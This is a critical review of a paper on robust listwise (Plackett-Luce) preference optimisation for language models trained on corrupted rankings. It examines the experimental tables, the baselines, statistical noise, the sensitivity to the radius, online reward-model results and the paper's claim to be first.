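For the offline tests, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt. They corrupted a share ε of the training rankings in one of two ways:

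- **Near-tie corruption** swaps the two neighbouring responses whose annotation scores are closest.
- **Top-rank corruption** moves a lower-ranked response to first place.

Swapping two nearly tied responses reverses one of the six pairs, so the corrupted ranking still has a Kendall's tau of 0.67 with the original. Moving the second, third or fourth response to first place reverses one, two or three pairs, respectively. If each of these moves is equally likely, the average tau is 0.33.

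The table gives Kendall's tau between the model's ranking and the original one on test prompts with clean labels.

| Model and training labels | DPO | TV-DR-DPO | KLDPO | PL | Robust PL, ρ = 0.05 | Robust PL, ρ = 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B, clean | 0.298 | 0.282 | 0.277 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.284 |
| 0.6B, near-tie, ε = 0.4 | 0.266 | 0.270 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.264 |
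| 0.6B, near-tie, ε = 1 | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.246 | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.246 |
| 0.6B, top-rank, ε = 0.4 | 0.244 | 0.229 | 0.263 | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.236 |
| 0.6B, top-rank, ε = 1 | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| 8B, clean | 0.316 | 0.338 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| 8B, near-tie, ε = 0.4 | 0.291 | 0.319 | 0.318 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| 8B, near-tie, ε = 1 | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
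| 8B, top-rank, ε = 0.4 | 0.302 | 0.282 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| 8B, top-rank, ε = 1 | 0.039 | −0.056 | −0.016 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

At ρ = 0.05, robust PL beats ordinary PL in all eight corrupted settings but loses in both clean ones. With the same ρ, it also wins all six corrupted comparisons on two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and is slightly behind on clean labels. Over the four models, the average gain under corruption is 0.018 and the average loss on clean labels is 0.010. The effect is small, but its direction is consistent enough that I doubt it is all chance.

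At ρ = 0.10, robust PL loses its advantage and performs worse than ordinary PL in seven of the eight corrupted settings on Qwen3.

Robust PL gains the most under severe top-rank corruption, 0.035 on the small model and 0.043 on the large one. Wu and colleagues explain that errors at the top affect the early choices, which dominate the PL likelihood. But robust PL recovers only a fraction of the lost accuracy. On the 8B model, its tau of 0.146 means that it orders about 57% of pairs correctly, compared with 68% for PL trained on clean labels.

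When trained on clean labels, the 0.6B model averaged 61.2 with PL and 62.6 with robust PL on RewardBench, a test for reward models, while the 8B model averaged 62.0 with both. The correction does no visible harm here, but the benchmark does not separate these models well, since the 8B model scores about the same as the 0.6B one.

### TV-DR-DPO and KLDPO on corrupted rankings

When every ranking is corrupted at the top, both methods do worse than plain DPO on both models, and on the 8B model their rankings are slightly worse than random. Many of the high-loss pairs that the methods favour are wrong after this kind of corruption.

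The hyperparameter sweeps show the same pattern more gradually. On the 0.6B model, raising TV-DR-DPO's radius from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers tau from 0.270 to 0.119 with 40% near-tie corruption, and from 0.282 to 0.189 with clean labels. Strong reweighting hurts in both cases, but more when some labels are wrong. KLDPO did best at a temperature of 1, the highest value tried and therefore the closest to ordinary DPO. A higher temperature might have done better.

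Under near-tie corruption, which is milder, the two methods beat DPO by about 0.03 on the 8B model. They also beat it by 0.015 to 0.022 on clean labels, so the gain under corruption is weak evidence of robustness to errors.

KLDPO, as Xu and colleagues designed it, and TV-DR-DPO were unlikely to do well in this comparison, because neither targets wrong labels. Dr. DPO and rDPO do, but the experiments include neither. Wu and colleagues point out that flipping a binary label has no unique counterpart for a ranking. That is a reason to design new corruptions, but it doesn't justify leaving out rDPO, which can train on the same chosen–rejected pairs as the other baselines. Dr. DPO's formula can also be applied to the PL loss without changes. At β′ = 1 it would give the list with the wrongly promoted C about 0.14 times the weight of the correctly ranked one, whereas robust PL keeps the push on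 C at full strength.

### How much of the gain comes from lists

Under severe top-rank corruption on the 8B model, replacing DPO with ordinary PL raises tau by 0.064, and adding the adversary raises it by a further 0.043. PL therefore accounts for about 60% of the total gain, compared with 70% on the 0.6B model. With 40% top-rank corruption on Qwen2.5-7B, tau is 0.138 for DPO, 0.341 for PL and 0.356 for robust PL, so the adversary accounts for only 7% of the gain.

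Even the part due to PL may come more from the data than from the loss. The pairwise methods train only on chosen–rejected comparisons, while PL trains on the whole ranking. Top-rank corruption especially damages chosen–rejected pairs because it always makes the chosen response the wrong one. The paper does not explain how the rejected response is picked, but neither obvious choice works well. If it is the lowest-ranked response, the truly best response never appears in a corrupted pair. If it is a random other response, the best response can appear only as the rejected one.

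The full ranking is much more robust. Promoting one response leaves the other three in the correct order, so PL's second and third choices are still correct. If each lower-ranked response is equally likely to be promoted, each of the six pairs is in the right order two-thirds of the time, even at ε = 1. DPO on all pairs would therefore also receive mostly correct labels. Zhao and colleagues found that using all pairs brought most of the benefit of lists on Mistral, and running the same baseline here would show whether PL itself adds anything.

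The experiments also do not compare robust PL with simpler ways of limiting the scores. When a label agrees with the scores, robust PL is ordinary PL with a little of the reversed ranking mixed in, which is a form of label smoothing. A larger β, fewer training steps or smoothing towards random rankings might have had a similar effect.

### Noise in the results and the choice of radius

The paper reports results for some settings twice, with different values. For Qwen3-0.6B on clean labels at ρ = 0.10, tau is 0.284 in the main results and 0.261 in the sweep over ρ. This 0.023 gap is larger than six of the eight gains over PL at ρ = 0.05 on Qwen3. A radius of 0.10 also does better than 0.05 in the main results but worse in the sweep. On Qwen2.5-0.5B with 40% top-rank corruption, ordinary PL scores 0.214 in one place and 0.203 in another. The differing values may come from separate training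 runs, but the paper does not specify this and gives no error bars.

The small test set also adds noise. In the Qwen3 sweeps, the shares of prompts with the right top response are all multiples of 1/300, which suggests 300 test prompts. With that many prompts, tau has a standard error of nearly 0.03 for rankings of four responses. Comparisons on the same prompts are more precise, but differences of 0.005 or 0.008 still mean little on their own.

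Some gains also shrink under a different measure. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, with every ranking subject to a near-tie swap, robust PL at ρ = 0.05 raises tau from 0.236 to 0.251 but leaves the share of correctly ordered pairs at 61.8%.

The sweeps over the radius give these values of tau:

| ρ | Qwen3-0.6B, clean | Qwen3-0.6B, near-tie, ε = 0.4 | Qwen2.5-0.5B, top-rank, ε = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (PL) | 0.291 | 0.268 | 0.203 |
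| 0.05 | 0.282 | 0.274 | 0.226 |
| 0.10 | 0.261 | 0.264 | 0.206 |
| 0.15 | 0.269 | 0.256 | 0.219 |
| 0.20 | 0.268 | 0.247 | 0.184 |
| 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.226 | 0.139 |
| 0.50 | 0.126 | 0.103 | 0.092 |
| 0.70 | 0.043 | 0.033 | −0.036 |
| 1.00 | −0.054 | −0.053 | −0.034 |

The collapse at large radii follows from the loss. For lists of four, once ρ reaches about 0.59, equal scores minimise the robust loss on every list, whatever its label, so the model does best by staying at the reference model. At ρ = 1, the loss no longer depends on the label.

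The best radius ρ is also far below the share of corrupted rankings. With 40% of rankings corrupted, ρ = 0.05 works best, because the adversary's reversals are much worse than the actual errors. Near-tie corruption at ε = 0.4 reverses an average of 0.4 pairs per list, and reversing a whole list of four with probability 0.05 already reverses an average of 0.3. A developer who set ρ to the estimated error rate would lose accuracy, and the theory doesn't show how to convert that rate into the right ρ. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ρ needs tuning, but they tuned it against clean rankings, which a developer with noisy data may not have.

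### Online training with a reward model

In the online tests, the current model writes two or four responses to each prompt, and a frozen reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, ranks them. The table gives the average reward gain over the model before preference training, and the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the dataset's chosen response. Before preference training, that percentage was 5.9% for the 0.6B model and 24.6% for the 8B model.

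| Model and radius | Reward gain, K = 2 | Reward gain, K = 4 | GPT-4 wins (%), K = 2 | GPT-4 wins (%), K = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B, ρ = 0 | 252.5 | 261.5 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.6B, ρ = 0.02 | 333.0 | 350.1 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| 0.6B, ρ = 0.05 | 189.4 | 341.3 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 8B, ρ = 0 | 482.1 | 467.0 | 25.0 | 23.8 |
| 8B, ρ = 0.02 | 407.4 | 426.7 | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| 8B, ρ = 0.05 | 584.6 | 610.7 | 27.7 | 28.9 |
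| 8B, ρ = 0.10 | not tested | 484.0 | not tested | 25.8 |

Among models trained without an adversary, GPT-4 prefers those trained on lists of two responses to those trained on lists of four, at both model sizes. Wu and colleagues suggest that a list of four contains more errors because the reward model has to make finer distinctions, and that robust PL makes such lists usable.

*ResponseRank* (2025) provides some independent support for the idea that longer rankings are more fragile. It trains reward models on rankings that order comparisons by preference strength. When the strength values carried no information, performance fell sharply as the rankings grew longer. When the researchers shuffled the values of half the annotations, the standard version fell below a Bradley–Terry baseline, while a version with rankings of only two items was much more robust. The items in these rankings are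 comparisons, so the parallel with ranked responses is loose.

The results only weakly support the claim that robustness matters more for lists. At its best radius, each model gains nearly as much with K = 2 as with K = 4. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1/256, which suggests 256 test prompts. If so, the best 8B model trained with lists of four won 74 comparisons, and the best trained with pairs won 71. For the 0.6B model, the counts are 27 and 26. When ties are included, the 8B model does slightly better with pairs (48.8%) than with lists (48.0%). The K = 4 runs also generate twice as many responses per prompt.

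Lists of four have a higher reward than lists of two in all four comparisons at the same positive radius. The difference is clearest for the 0.6B model at ρ = 0.05, where the gain is 341 with four responses and 189 with two, so longer lists may be less sensitive to the choice of radius. But the best radius is 0.02 for one model and 0.05 for the other, and on the 8B model a radius of 0.02 gives a lower reward than ordinary training for both list lengths. Because each setting was run only once and the pattern is so irregular, the effect of ρ is hard to separate from chance.

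### The claim to be first

Wu and colleagues believe they are the first to study robust listwise preference optimisation for language models under uncertainty about the ranking label. That claim depends on the qualifier about label uncertainty, because Zhu and colleagues had already put the PL loss inside a KL-robust objective in April 2025. Their ablation includes a version without calibration weights, which is plain DRO on lists. One reason they gave for developing DoRA was that earlier robust methods relied on the Bradley–Terry model. So robust training on ranked lists was not new in 2026, and Wu and colleagues do not cite the earlier paper.

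The ambiguity set is new relative to DoRA, which can change a list's weight but not its order. A developer could combine the two methods by using the robust PL loss inside DoRA's objective.

The omission matters more for the experiments than for the question of who was first. KL-robust PL would have been a better baseline than KLDPO, because it uses the same rankings as robust PL and differs only in what the adversary may change. KL-robust PL might well do badly on corrupted rankings, and showing this would have been much stronger evidence for letting the adversary change the label.
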